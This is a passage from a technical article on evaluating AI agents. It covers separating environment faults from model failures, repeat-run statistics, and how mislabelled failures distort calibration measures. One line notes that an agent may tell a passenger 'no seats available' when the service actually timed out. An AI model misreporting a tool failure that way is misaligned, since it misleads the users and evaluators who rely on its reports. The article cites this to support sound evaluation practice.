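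The effect on the success rate doesn't have this ambiguity. Success is 0.75 in a working environment and 0.65 as deployed, so the outages lower the success rate by 10 percentage points. This difference matters more for calibration than any percentage of the variance, because switching from one target to the other changes the average gap by that amount.

### Estimating the parts from a limited number of runs

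Measured cell rates also contain chance. With five runs per cell, the two timetable cells, which both have a true rate of 0.5, would typically differ by about 0.3, and a naive calculation would count this difference as interaction. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of trained agents in a grid world, crosses training seeds with maps and corrects for chance with the standard analysis-of-variance estimators. Applied to $J$ environment conditions, $K$ plans and $R$ runs per cell, they are

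$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}=\mathrm{MS}_{\text{rest}},\quad \hat\sigma^2_{\text{int}}=\frac{\mathrm{MS}_{\text{int}}-\mathrm{MS}_{\text{rest}}}{R},\quad \hat\sigma^2_{\text{env}}=\frac{\mathrm{MS}_{\text{env}}-\mathrm{MS}_{\text{int}}}{KR},\quad \hat\sigma^2_{\text{plan}}=\frac{\mathrm{MS}_{\text{plan}}-\mathrm{MS}_{\text{int}}}{JR}.$$

Here $\mathrm{MS}_{\text{rest}}$ is the average sample variance within a cell. $\mathrm{MS}_{\text{env}}$ is $KR$ times the sample variance of the condition averages, and $\mathrm{MS}_{\text{plan}}$ is $JR$ times that of the plan averages. $\mathrm{MS}_{\text{int}}$ is $R/((J-1)(K-1))$ times the sum of squared residuals, where each residual is a cell's rate minus its plan average and its condition average, plus the overall average. These estimators treat the conditions as a random sample from deployment, so the evaluator should draw them in proportion to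 how often they occur there.

A single run per cell ($R = 1$) gives no estimate of the variance within a cell, so the interaction can't be separated from the remaining random variation. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of benchmarks graded by a language model, uses three runs per cell for this reason.

The remaining chance can have several causes. When a timetable booking fails, another traveller may have taken the seat, or the model may have worded a later step badly. The grader can also add noise, which an evaluator can measure by holding everything else fixed. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) had its grader, a language model, score the same trajectories three times. The success rate had a standard deviation of 0.95 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.79 for Kimi 2.6, compared with 1.21 and 0.70 for complete reruns. Complete reruns include the grader's noise, so their true spread should be at least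 as large, but Kimi's measured spread was smaller. Three repetitions are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely, so the results don't show how much of the spread comes from the grader.

When a grader is an ordinary program, reading its code can show whether it gives identical final states the same verdict. *AgentRewind* (2026) checked all 82 of its grading programs and found none that drew random numbers for a verdict or used the network, so identical final states received identical verdicts.

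### What existing studies have measured

The largest of three studies of agent noise, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), repeats runs without holding any part of the environment constant. It uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent fixes a reported problem in real software and automated tests check the fix. The study tested three models at two temperatures in two scaffolds, the software that connects a model to its tools. Temperature sets how randomly the software picks each token, and at 0 it always picks the most probable one. Ten passes through the benchmark for each of the twelve combinations gave 60,000 trajectories.

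The best and worst of the ten passes within a combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. This range grows with the number of passes, so the standard deviations, which were 0.7 to 1.8 points, are easier to compare with other studies. Setting the temperature to 0 didn't remove the variation, and Qwen3-32B still scored from 19.8% to 25.2% in one scaffold.

Part of this variation comes from the software that runs the model, because rounding and the grouping of requests can change which token is most probable. In one example at temperature 0, two runs were identical for 93 tokens and then diverged in the model's reasoning. One run fixed the bug, and the other put its change in the wrong place. The environment can't have caused the initial divergence, because neither run had called a tool yet. But Bjarnason and colleagues never held the tool responses or the model's output fixed, so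 their spreads combine variation from the model and the environment in unknown proportions.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, summarise repeated runs in a single number, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It is the share of all variance that comes from differences between tasks:

$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}.$$

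Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of success rates across tasks, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance across repeated runs of the same task. An ICC near 1 means the agent almost always succeeds or almost always fails on each task.

They ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on each of the 165 questions in GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. The ICC ranged from 0.304, for GPT-4o on the hardest of three levels, to 0.774, for GPT-5 on the easiest. These figures don't separate variation in the model from variation in its environment. The search tool could return different pages each time, runs longer than 120 seconds counted as wrong, and another language model graded the answers. In the rebooking example, the whole variance of 0.2275, including the effect of the outages, would count toward $\sigma_w^2$.

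The ICC also depends on how much the tasks differ, so a higher value doesn't necessarily mean a steadier agent. On GAIA's hardest level, Mustahsan and colleagues interpret the rise from 0.304 for GPT-4o to 0.629 for GPT-5 as a gain in consistency. But $\sigma_w^2$, calculated from their variances, was about 0.044 for GPT-4o and 0.094 for GPT-5, so GPT-5 varied about twice as much between runs of the same question. GPT-4o had the lower ICC because it succeeded on only 6.6% of its attempts, which left little room for its success rate to differ between questions.

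Unlike the other two studies, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) deliberately changed the environment. It used Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which an agent solves tasks on a command line inside a container, an isolated environment with its own memory and processor limits. Anthropic kept the model, scaffold and tasks the same and tried six resource settings, from strict enforcement of each task's recommended resources to no cap. Under strict enforcement, the system stopped a container as soon as it exceeded its limit.

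| Change in the resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| From strict to three times the recommendation | 5.8% to 2.1% | No clear change (p = 0.40) |
| From three times to no cap | 2.1% to 0.5% | Up almost 4 points |
| From strict to no cap | 5.8% to 0.5% | Up 6 points (p < 0.01) |

Tripling the memory limit prevented crashes in 3.7% of runs but hardly changed the success rate. Anthropic explains that most tasks that crashed under the strict limit would have failed anyway, because the agent was not on the way to a correct solution when it ran out of memory. Counting every crash as a false failure would therefore overstate how often the agent succeeds in a working environment. Deciding which crashes were false failures requires examining individual runs.

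Above three times the recommended memory, agents could use solutions that had been impossible with less. In one task, some models start by installing many data-science packages, which exhausts the memory under a tight limit, while others write the mathematics themselves and need little. This is the same interaction as in the rebooking example, with memory in place of the availability service. If the benchmark specifies a memory limit, a container that exceeds it isn't an environment fault, and runs without the limit don't measure working-environment success.

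The main result comes from a single Claude model, and Anthropic doesn't say how many times it repeated the runs. It reports that its other models showed an effect in the same direction, but gives no figures. Outside evidence supports the size of the effect. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) ran each model five times on the same benchmark and found that removing the memory and time limits raised success by roughly 5 to 10 points. Because they removed both limits together, their figure doesn't isolate memory. On SWE-bench, which needs fewer resources, Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that five times the memory added only 1.54 points.

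Evaluators also differ in how they handle broken runs. Gupta and colleagues count every infrastructure failure as a failed run. An analysis of Terminal-Bench in *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) instead excludes infrastructure failures other than time-outs, which made up roughly 27% of the original trials. In a crossed design, the evaluator should keep and label such runs, because removing them removes part of the effect the design measures.

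### Choosing the number of repeats

The right number depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. If the aim is an average success rate that holds for a broad population of tasks, new tasks are worth more than repeats. With $n$ tasks and $T$ runs of each, the variance of the average is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{nT}.$$

For a fixed total of $nT$ runs, the second term stays the same, so only adding tasks can reduce the variance. Mustahsan and colleagues compare two ways to split 400 runs when $\sigma_b^2$ is five times $\sigma_w^2$. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each.

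Treating repeated runs as new tasks makes the result look more precise than it is. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. The correct standard error of the average was 0.073, but a calculation that treated all 400 runs as independent gave 0.025.

*Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for versions of a coding task that keep its meaning. With a fixed budget, one run on each version gives the most precise average. But separating the interaction from the remaining randomness takes at least two runs per cell.

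To measure what the environment does to a fixed set of tasks, the evaluator compares the success rates under two conditions. Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the variances of a single run's outcome under each condition and $\Delta$ the smallest difference worth detecting. The number of runs needed in each condition is about

$$n\ge\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,(v_1+v_2)}{\Delta^2}.$$

The two $z$ values come from the normal distribution and are 1.96 and 0.84 for a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Bjarnason and colleagues use the equal-variance version, with one pass through the benchmark as the unit. With their median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 passes per agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36.

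For the rebooking task, the variance of a run is 0.2275 with the service as deployed and 0.1875 with the service always up. Detecting the 10-point difference takes 7.84 × 0.415 / 0.01, or about 326 runs under each condition. With 50 tasks that behave like this one, the evaluator needs seven repeats per task under each condition.

Pairing the runs reduces this number considerably. The evaluator runs the agent in the deployed environment and repeats a run with a working service only if the agent called the service while it was down. All other runs would be the same under both conditions, so their outcomes count for both. The outcome differs in only 10% of pairs, so the variance of the difference is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and about 71 pairs are enough. The reduction is smaller in real runs, because the model's wording can change after the repeated call. According to *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce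 Variance?* (2025), pairing helps when paired outcomes are positively correlated and loses no efficiency when they are uncorrelated.

The formula needs an estimate of the variance, and the overall success rate gives a poor one. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) ran a small coding agent eight times on each of 128 tasks. The agent failed every run on 83 tasks and succeeded on every run on 10, so only 35 had mixed results. Assuming that every run had the same 19.5% chance of success gave a standard deviation of 1.75 points for a 512-run session, whereas using the variation within tasks gave 1.01. Because the required number of runs is proportional to the variance, the first calculation would require about three times as many runs as necessary. A pilot with three runs per task and condition gives a better estimate, and the evaluator can then add runs until there are as many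 as the formula requires.

Mustahsan and colleagues recommend 8 to 16 runs per task, and at least 32 for complex reasoning, because their ICC estimates stabilize at about those run counts. Much of the change in their estimates as runs are added comes from a correctable bias. They estimate $\sigma_b^2$ as the variance of the task averages, which still contains $\sigma_w^2/T$ of chance variation. If the true ICC is about 0.66, this formula gives about 0.71 with two runs per task. Their estimates for GPT-4o on GAIA's middle level were 0.706 with two runs and 0.662 with 64. Subtracting $\sigma_w^2/T$ from the variance of the task averages removes the bias without extra runs.

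A calibration study needs the required number of runs at each confidence level. If the agent states a confidence of 0.8 in a quarter of its runs, measuring the environment's effect on the gap at 0.8 takes about four times the required number of runs in total.

### Noise is not ignorance

More repeats make the variance estimates more precise, but they don't measure what the model doesn't know. The model that is wrong about the discount-ticket rule fails on such a ticket whether the service is up or down, so all four variance terms are 0. Estimating that uncertainty requires other evidence, such as disagreement among several models.

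The 83 coding tasks that the agent never solved in eight runs pose the same problem. The agent may lack the skill, or the tasks may have a permanent fault, such as a missing file or a grader that rejects correct answers. In either case, all eight runs in the same environment fail. Changing the environment can reveal a permanent fault only if one of the conditions repairs it. For example, a crossed design that varies only the availability service would not reveal a grader that rejects every correct rebooking.

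## Deciding whether a failed run belongs to the tool or the model

Repeated runs show how much the environment lowers the success rate on average, but not which failures it caused. A study of working-environment success needs to know this for each run, because each run has its own confidence. An error message in the log isn't enough to show that the environment caused a failure. *VERSE* (2026) replayed 297 successful agent runs with a single fault inserted into one step. Across 3,868 replays and fifteen kinds of fault, only 35.7% failed. So an agent can hit a fault and still fail for another reason. The evaluator has to find out whether something in the environment went wrong, and then whether the run would have succeeded without it.

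### What to log for each call

The agent's own account of a call is not reliable evidence, since it may report a time-out to the passenger as "no seats available". The log should therefore hold, for every call:

- **Request:** the exact arguments, including any that the scaffold adds.
- **Response:** the full text as the service sent it and as the agent received it, because the scaffold may shorten it.
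- **Status:** success, error code, time-out or no reply.
- **Timing:** the start, the duration and the time limit in force.
- **Retries:** every attempt, including those that the connecting software makes without the agent seeing them.
- **Resource use:** peak memory and processor use, the limits, and the reason for any forced stop.

The evaluator also needs the grader's input, its verdict and the check that failed.

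In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted ten types of fault into five multi-agent applications and checked what each left in the log. A failed tool left an error status, a slow tool left a long duration, and a loop left at least three calls with the same name and input. Duration was a weak signal when the call triggered a variable amount of work. For example, a delay of about 15 seconds in a message between agents changed the measured duration by anything from −3 to +26 seconds. A corrupted response had a normal status, and they could confirm it only by comparing the run with a fault-free run on the same input. For the rebooking agent, a copy of the seat database from the time of the call would serve the same purpose.

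### A first sort

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises evaluators to rule out the grader and the execution environment before blaming the agent. The table follows that order.

| Category | What the records show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grader fault | The final state is correct but the verdict is failure | The agent books a permitted flight that the grader doesn't accept |
| Fault beyond the agent's influence | A valid request meets an error, and so do other valid requests | The availability service is down for everyone |
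| Fault the agent provoked | The error follows from what the agent sent or did | The agent sends a date in the wrong format |
| Silent wrong output | The status is normal but the response contradicts a reliable source | The service returns an empty list for a route with free seats |
| Unclear | The evidence is missing or conflicting | One search times out and no other call was made near that time |

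A failed run that fits none of these categories counts as the model's failure. A tool can return wrong output that looks normal, so the evaluator should also check a sample of these runs against the reference data.

Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, use a simpler scheme with three labels. An outage is non-agentic, wrong arguments are agentic, and a malformed response that the agent failed to check is mixed. Of 1,196 failures reported on GitHub, they labeled 51.7% agentic, 47.5% non-agentic and 0.8% mixed. These shares don't estimate how often tools cause failures in deployment, because they cover only problems that someone reported in enough detail to classify. The mixed label also covers cases where the evidence doesn't point to one main cause. A calibration study should keep these unclear cases separate from true joint causes, since further testing may resolve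 them.

When a tool silently returns wrong output, the agent may or may not have been able to notice. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that later tool calls may reveal the true state before the error does its damage, afterwards, or never. The difference matters for comparing how agents recover, but not for working-environment success. A fair standard for that comparison comes from *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which counts a step as an error only if it was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time. By this standard, an agent that receives one empty list and reports no seats has made no error, unless it saw free seats on the same flight two steps earlier.

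### Three tests for unclear cases

The easiest test is to repeat the identical call. If the repeat returns a seat list, the time-out was temporary. If it also fails, either the service is down or the request is invalid, and the evaluator can tell which by sending a request known to be valid at the same moment. One repeat is too few when faults are intermittent. If each call fails independently 20% of the time, a valid request will fail on three repeats in a row only 0.8% of the time.

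Repeating a tool call does not show whether the run would otherwise have succeeded, and it cannot detect a response that is wrong every time. The service may also have recovered or the seats may have sold before the repeat. Calls that change data need a restored copy of the database, since repeating a booking call on the live system could buy a second seat.

To learn whether the fault caused the run to fail, the evaluator can restore the conversation and database to their state at the faulty call, insert the response a working service would have returned, and let the agent continue. The model samples its words, so the evaluator needs to run several continuations. If 7 of 10 succeed, the run's estimated chance of success in a working environment is 0.7, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.40 to 0.89. The evaluator can then compare these with continuations that keep the original faulty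 response. If those succeed just as often, the fault didn't lower the chance of success. The evaluator should also give back any time or steps that the fault used up.

Resuming a run requires rebuilding its exact state, which often fails. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, re-executed the recorded commands of coding runs in fresh containers and compared every output and changed file with the recording. Even ignoring differences in timestamps, temporary paths and similar values, they could rebuild only 70 of 94 runs. The other 24 printed values that changed between executions. Dropping such runs may remove some of the noisiest environments from the study. A successful continuation also doesn't show whether the tool or the model caused the fault, since an agent may recover well from an error it provoked.

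The third test runs a known correct solution in the same environment under the same limits. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends having a reference solution for every task. If that solution fails, the task, a tool or the grader is broken, and every failed run on that task is suspect. According to Anthropic, a 0% success rate over many runs is also more often a sign of a broken task than of an incapable agent. In the experiments of Shen and colleagues, the agent failed all eight attempts at 28 of 150 coding tasks, which would be natural candidates for this test.

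If the reference solution passes, the task is solvable and the grader accepts at least one correct answer, but it may still reject others. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research results, a grader that expected 96.124991… rejected 96.12. After Anthropic fixed this and other faults and used a less restrictive scaffold, the score of its model Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 42% to 95%. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in the SWE-bench Pro benchmark were broken, some because their tests rejected working solutions. A reference solution also doesn't test the tools it never calls, and a single pass can miss an intermittent fault. If the grader rejects an agent's final state that looks correct, someone has to check that state by hand.

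### A time-out that the agent's query caused

Suppose the rebooking agent needs one seat to Lisbon tomorrow, but asks the availability service for every free seat on every route in the next thirty days. The query times out after 30 seconds, and does so again each of the three times the evaluator repeats it. A search for one route on one day returns within a second. The service was up, so the query caused the time-out.

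Whether a search that times out over a long date range counts as a tool fault depends on the tool's documentation. If the documentation limits searches to seven days, the failure belongs to the model because the agent exceeded the limit. If it allows any range, the failure is a tool fault, even though a narrower query would have avoided it. If it doesn't specify a range, no test can settle the question, and the evaluator needs a rule fixed before sorting begins. One workable rule is to count the failure against the model if the agent had already seen the same query time out and sent it again unchanged. Li and colleagues similarly classify repeated retries that ignore the error as an agentic failure.

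The agent and the service can also both be at fault. Suppose the agent sends an oversized search and the service hangs instead of returning the documented error message, which asks for a shorter range. The correct response to insert is that message rather than a list of seats. If the agent then narrows its search and completes the booking in 8 of 10 continuations, the missing message removed most of the run's chance of success. If it sends the same query again or gives up, the model would have failed anyway.

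### A task that runs out of memory

Anthropic found that installing large packages can exhaust the container's memory in bn-fit-modify, a Terminal-Bench task that asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network (a statistical model of how variables depend on one another). This happens before the agent has written any of its solution, although the task has a lean solution that uses only Python's standard library.

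The three tests would give clear results here, but they wouldn't settle whether the failure belongs to the tool or the model. A repeated installation under the same limit should run out of memory again. The installation works with more memory, so a resumed run might well succeed. The lean solution shows that the task can be solved under the limit. The failure thus required both the limit and the model's choice of method, so the evaluator has to ask what limit the task specified and how the system enforced it.

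Container software has separate settings for the memory it guarantees a container and the level at which it kills the container. Anthropic's system initially set both to the task's recommended value, so a momentary spike could kill a run that would otherwise have succeeded. The official Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard uses a system that allows temporary excess. If that system would have allowed the spike, the kill is an environment fault. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks publish both values for each task, and it considers a kill level of three times the recommended value a reasonable compromise for Terminal-Bench 2.0.

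If the kill level is published, the logged memory use can show whether the failure belongs to the tool or the model. If the installation exceeded that level, the agent caused the fault and the failure counts against the model. If the system killed the container below that level, perhaps because the host machine was short of memory, the agent had no influence over the fault. The record should also note whether the agent could see the limit. Killing the container may end the run at once, so a model that never saw the limit may have no chance to try the lean method afterwards. That failure still counts, but it reveals less about the model's judgement than ignoring a stated limit would.

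### How far people and automated judges agree

Researchers usually report agreement between two people as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matching labels and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), a person and a language model judged whether an agent had treated a tool's result as a problem. They agreed on 85.9% of 92 cases, but kappa was 0.69 because they would have agreed on about 55% by chance. With three labels, which separated agents that acknowledged a problem from those that explained it away, kappa was only 0.47.

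Li and colleagues measured how well two annotators agreed on the cause of a failure. The second annotator, who hadn't seen the first one's labels, sorted 150 failures from GitHub and 80 from the research literature into agentic, non-agentic and mixed. Agreement had been only about 0.3 to 0.4 in an earlier pilot, before the team refined its definitions and boundary rules.

Other studies had annotators identify the step that went wrong. Rahman and colleagues had two annotators mark the first mistake in each of 2,518 runs. In *CodeTracer* (2026), the annotators had the reference solution and could use the environment to settle doubtful cases. Two people independently labelled a random 15% of the runs. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), the annotators labelled long coding runs with suggestions from language models, which may have made their labels more similar.

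| Study | What the annotators decided | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Agentic, non-agentic or mixed | 0.71 (GitHub), 0.79 (literature) |
| Rahman and colleagues | Whether the run contains a mistake | 0.77 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Which step was the first mistake | 0.73 |
| *CodeTracer* | The earliest decision that led to the failure | 0.73 |
| *TRAJDEBUG* | The critical error step | 0.67 |

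Agreement is much lower when annotators share no rule. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 289 logs to three experts and let each mark any steps that led to failure. All three marked the same step in only 16.2% of cases, and 56.1% of the marked steps were chosen by only one expert. For example, one expert might expect the agent to search the web first, while another accepts writing code first. The researchers conclude that many failures have no single root cause. However, part of the disagreement must come from the lack of a shared rule.

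Careful labelling is also slow. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three experts spent about 84 hours labelling 184 failures, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Much of the work was deciding whether the tool or the model was at fault. When an agent failed to find a fact online, the experts had to visit the websites to see whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it.

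Automated judges have done worse than people on natural failures. Zhang, Yin and colleagues asked language models which agent in a team was responsible for a failure and at which step, and the best results were 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. Rahman and colleagues tested six newer models, and the best located the first mistake in 26.8% of software-engineering runs and 32.3% of terminal runs. Zhang, Li and colleagues inserted environment faults of ten types. The best model identified the type in 24.8% of cases, and no model got both type and location right in more than 22%.

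In and colleagues attribute such results partly to benchmarks that accept only one answer. They scored how well a model's ranking of suspect steps matched the experts' ranking, on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on a hand-built team of agents, compared with 0.13 for random ranking. The model's ranking is better than random, but it is useful for suggesting where to look rather than for deciding what was at fault.

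Judges can do well when the fault is clear and the cause is known. In *VERSE*, the judge found the exact step in 95.6% of 135 runs that failed because of corrupted tool arguments. Its verdicts with confidence above 0.85 were right 95% of the time and covered 45% of the cases. An evaluator could accept confident verdicts and send the rest to people, after checking that the threshold also works on natural failures, which are often harder to judge than single inserted faults.

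Agreement doesn't show that a label is right, however. Shen and colleagues restarted 47 failed runs from many of their steps and measured how the chance of success changed. It didn't drop at 66% of the steps that four automated judges marked as the first mistake, and only 7 of the judges' 188 answers named the step with the largest drop. There was also no drop at 5 of the 10 steps tested from a human annotator's labels. In 30 of the 47 runs the chance of success fell gradually, with no single step accounting for half the loss. These were coding runs by one agent, and results may differ elsewhere, but the findings favour the resume test over reading the log. The test is also easier to apply to a tool fault than to a reasoning mistake, because the log already shows where the tool fault occurred.

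Adding more judges won't necessarily help. In the same study, two closely related models gave the same answer on 52 of 57 runs, yet each found a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends recording the automated proposal separately from the final decision, which a person signs. Anthropic advises letting a judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information. Whoever assigns the cause should not see the agent's confidence. Someone who knows the agent was 95% sure may search harder for a tool fault, which would make the agent look better calibrated than it is.

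### Four treatments of a run that hit a fault

After the sorting, the evaluator can count a fault-hit run as a failure, exclude it, rerun it, or treat its outcome as unknown.

Counting a run that failed because of an environment fault as a failure suits as-deployed success, provided that the same fault would occur in deployment. Mustahsan and colleagues counted every run over 120 seconds as wrong because they wanted to reflect real deployment. This is reasonable for an operator who also cuts runs off at 120 seconds, but not for one who would wait five minutes. Crashes of the evaluator's own test machines should be excluded from as-deployed success if the live system runs elsewhere. For working-environment success, counting runs with environment faults as failures blames the model for those faults.

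Excluding runs that failed because of the tool is simple and leaves the other records unchanged. It avoids bias only if, at each confidence level, the excluded runs would otherwise have succeeded as often as the rest. Long tasks are more likely to exceed a time limit and are probably harder too, so excluding runs that time out would make the agent look more successful than it is.

A rerun keeps the task in the study, but it can erase failures that the agent caused. Shen and colleagues excluded and reran 178 continuations in which the system had killed a process or the evaluation couldn't finish. Most came from one coding task where the natural wrong fix is an endless loop. The stuck process can look like an infrastructure problem even though the agent wrote the loop. They acknowledge that rerunning could only raise the measured success on that task. Evaluators should therefore rerun only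 after a fault the agent couldn't have influenced, and pair the new outcome with the confidence from the new run.

Treating the outcome as unknown keeps the run and its confidence in the data without guessing the cause. The evaluator can then compute the results twice, counting every unknown run first as a failure and then as a success. The true figure lies between the two, as long as the other labels are right. If many runs are unknown, the range may be too wide to show whether the agent is overconfident, which is a reason to spend effort on the three tests.

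For working-environment success, the treatment can follow from the category:

| Category | Treatment for working-environment success |
|---|---|
| Grader fault | Correct the verdict by hand |
| Fault beyond the agent's influence | Rerun, or resume with a correct response |
| Fault the agent provoked | Count as failure |
| Silent wrong output | Resume with a correct response |
| Unclear | Treat as unknown |

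The evaluator should set these rules before seeing any calibration figures and report how many runs fell into each category at each confidence level. The evaluator should also apply the same checks to a random sample of successful runs. If the evaluator checks only failed runs, every correction raises the success rate, and the evaluator won't notice if the grader wrongly passes bookings that break the fare rules.

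## How wrongly assigned failures distort calibration, and how to correct it

Some runs will still have the wrong outcome on record after the sorting, and an evaluator who skips the sorting will have many more of them. Their effect on calibration depends on how common each kind of mistake is. Take all the runs with the same confidence and let $q$ be their working-environment success rate. Let $A$ be the rate of false failures among the runs that would have succeeded in a working environment, and $B$ the rate of false successes among the runs that would have failed. (This $A$ has nothing to do with the actions $A_i$ in the trajectory formula.) The observed success rate is then

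$$s=q(1-A)+(1-q)B=B+(1-A-B)\,q .$$

Suppose outages spoil 10% of the rebookings that would have succeeded, and the grader passes 5% of those that would have failed. The table shows what an evaluator would measure for an agent whose confidence always equals its success rate when the environment works.

| Confidence, equal to $q$ | Observed success | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.220 | +0.020 |
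| 0.33 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.475 | −0.025 |
| 0.70 | 0.645 | −0.055 |
| 0.90 | 0.815 | −0.085 |

The agent is calibrated, but it looks overconfident at 0.9 and underconfident at 0.2. The two rates agree where $q=B/(A+B)$, which is one third here. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the same pattern for language models that grade answers. A judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones overstates accuracy when true accuracy is below 0.75 and understates it when true accuracy is above 0.75.

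The crossing point is even lower in the label noise model in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026), where a share $\epsilon$ of the labels in a data set with $k$ classes are replaced by another class at random. A correct prediction then counts as wrong with probability $\epsilon$, and a wrong one counts as correct with probability $\epsilon/(k-1)$, so the crossing point is $1/k$. With ten classes, a perfectly calibrated classifier looks overconfident at every confidence above 0.1.

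The same errors can hide real miscalibration. If an agent states 0.9 and the recorded success rate is also 0.9, then the true success rate $q$ must be $(0.9-0.05)/0.85=1$, and the agent is underconfident by 0.10. More runs only give a more precise estimate of the wrong rate. Hanada and Futami (2026) report in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* that averaging the labels of several fallible graders, or taking their majority vote, doesn't generally remove the distortion either.

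### Effects on resolution, AUROC and the Brier score

*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) writes resolution as the variance of the success rate given the forecast. If $A$ and $B$ are the same at every confidence, the observed rate is a constant plus $(1-A-B)$ times the true one, so

$$\mathrm{RES}_{\text{observed}}=\operatorname{Var}\big(B+(1-A-B)\,q\big)=(1-A-B)^2\,\operatorname{Var}(q)=(1-A-B)^2\,\mathrm{RES}_{\text{working}}.$$

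With $A=0.10$ and $B=0.05$, the factor is $0.85^2$, or about 0.72, so 28% of the resolution is lost. Suppose that in a working environment, ten of the twenty runs from the introduction have a success rate of 0.6 and the other ten have a rate of 0.2. The expected observed rates would be 0.56 and 0.22, resolution would fall from 0.04 to 0.029, and AUROC would fall from 0.71 to 0.68. If outages instead turned 30% of the would-be successes into failures, less than half of the resolution would remain. Anyone comparing agents tested in different environments could therefore conclude that one agent's confidence is less informative when only its service was less reliable.

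Wrongly assigned failures also worsen the Brier score. An agent that states 0.9 and succeeds 90% of the time has a true score of 0.09, but its measured score rises to 0.158 when these failures lower its observed success rate to 81.5%.

### Dropping failed runs

Many evaluators try to remove the environment's influence by discarding failures that show a tool error. Suppose the rebooking agent states a 0.7 chance of success on each of 100 runs, and 70 succeed. Twelve of the 30 failures show a tool error, but outages caused only four of them, and the agent provoked the error in the other eight. In six more runs, the agent hit an outage, searched again and succeeded.

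| Runs dropped | Success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70/100 = 0.70 | 0 |
| All twelve failures with a tool error | 70/88 = 0.795 | +0.095 |
| The four failures that came from outages | 70/96 = 0.729 | +0.029 |
| All ten runs that hit an outage | 64/90 = 0.711 | +0.011 |

Dropping all twelve is the worst choice, because eight of them were the model's mistakes. A gap of +0.095 on 88 runs is about twice its standard error, so the evaluator might well report that the agent is underconfident.

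Dropping only the four outage failures still biases the measured success rate upward. Removing a run has the same effect as assuming it would have succeeded as often as the remaining ones, so dropping these four credits them with nearly three successes. If outages strike at random, the ten runs that hit one would otherwise have succeeded about as often as the other ninety, or about seven times. Six of them succeeded despite the outage, which leaves about one success for the four that failed. This low rate is plausible because the agent had a chance to recover, and it did so in the runs that were going well. Similarly, most of the crashed runs in Anthropic's memory experiment would have failed anyway.

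Whether a run is excluded must therefore not depend on its outcome. Suppose the service logs a harmless time-out in 20 of the 100 runs, of which 14 succeed and 6 fail. Dropping only the 6 failures raises the success rate from 0.70 to 70/94, or 0.745, which makes the agent appear underconfident. Dropping all 20 runs leaves 56 successes in 80, so the rate stays at 0.70.

Even the outcome-blind rule fails when long or hard runs have more faults. Suppose 50 runs are short, with a success rate of 0.9, and 50 are long, with a rate of 0.5, so the overall success rate in a working environment is 0.70. Long runs make more searches, and any search can hit an outage, so outages affect 10% of the short runs and 30% of the long ones. Dropping every affected run leaves 45 short runs and 35 long ones. This sample has too many easy cases, which raises the success rate to 58/80, or 0.725.

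Agents succeed less often on long runs. Lin and colleagues had an agent answer 300 questions that require facts from several articles. It succeeded on 77% of the 201 runs that finished in three steps, but on 13% of the 15 runs that reached the six-step limit.

To correct the estimate, the evaluator can compute the success rate separately for short and long runs, then combine the two rates using the groups' original weights. In the example this gives $0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.5=0.70$. But the groups must be based on something fixed before the run, such as the number of flights in the booking. Lin and colleagues warn that a run's actual length reveals information about its outcome, and a fault can lengthen a run by forcing retries. Grouping also can't help when the agent's choices expose it to faults, as with the models that install large packages and then run out of memory. The evaluator has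 to classify and handle those runs one by one.

### Correcting the success rate

Instead of repairing every run, the evaluator can estimate $A$ and $B$ from a sample and solve the distortion formula for $q$:

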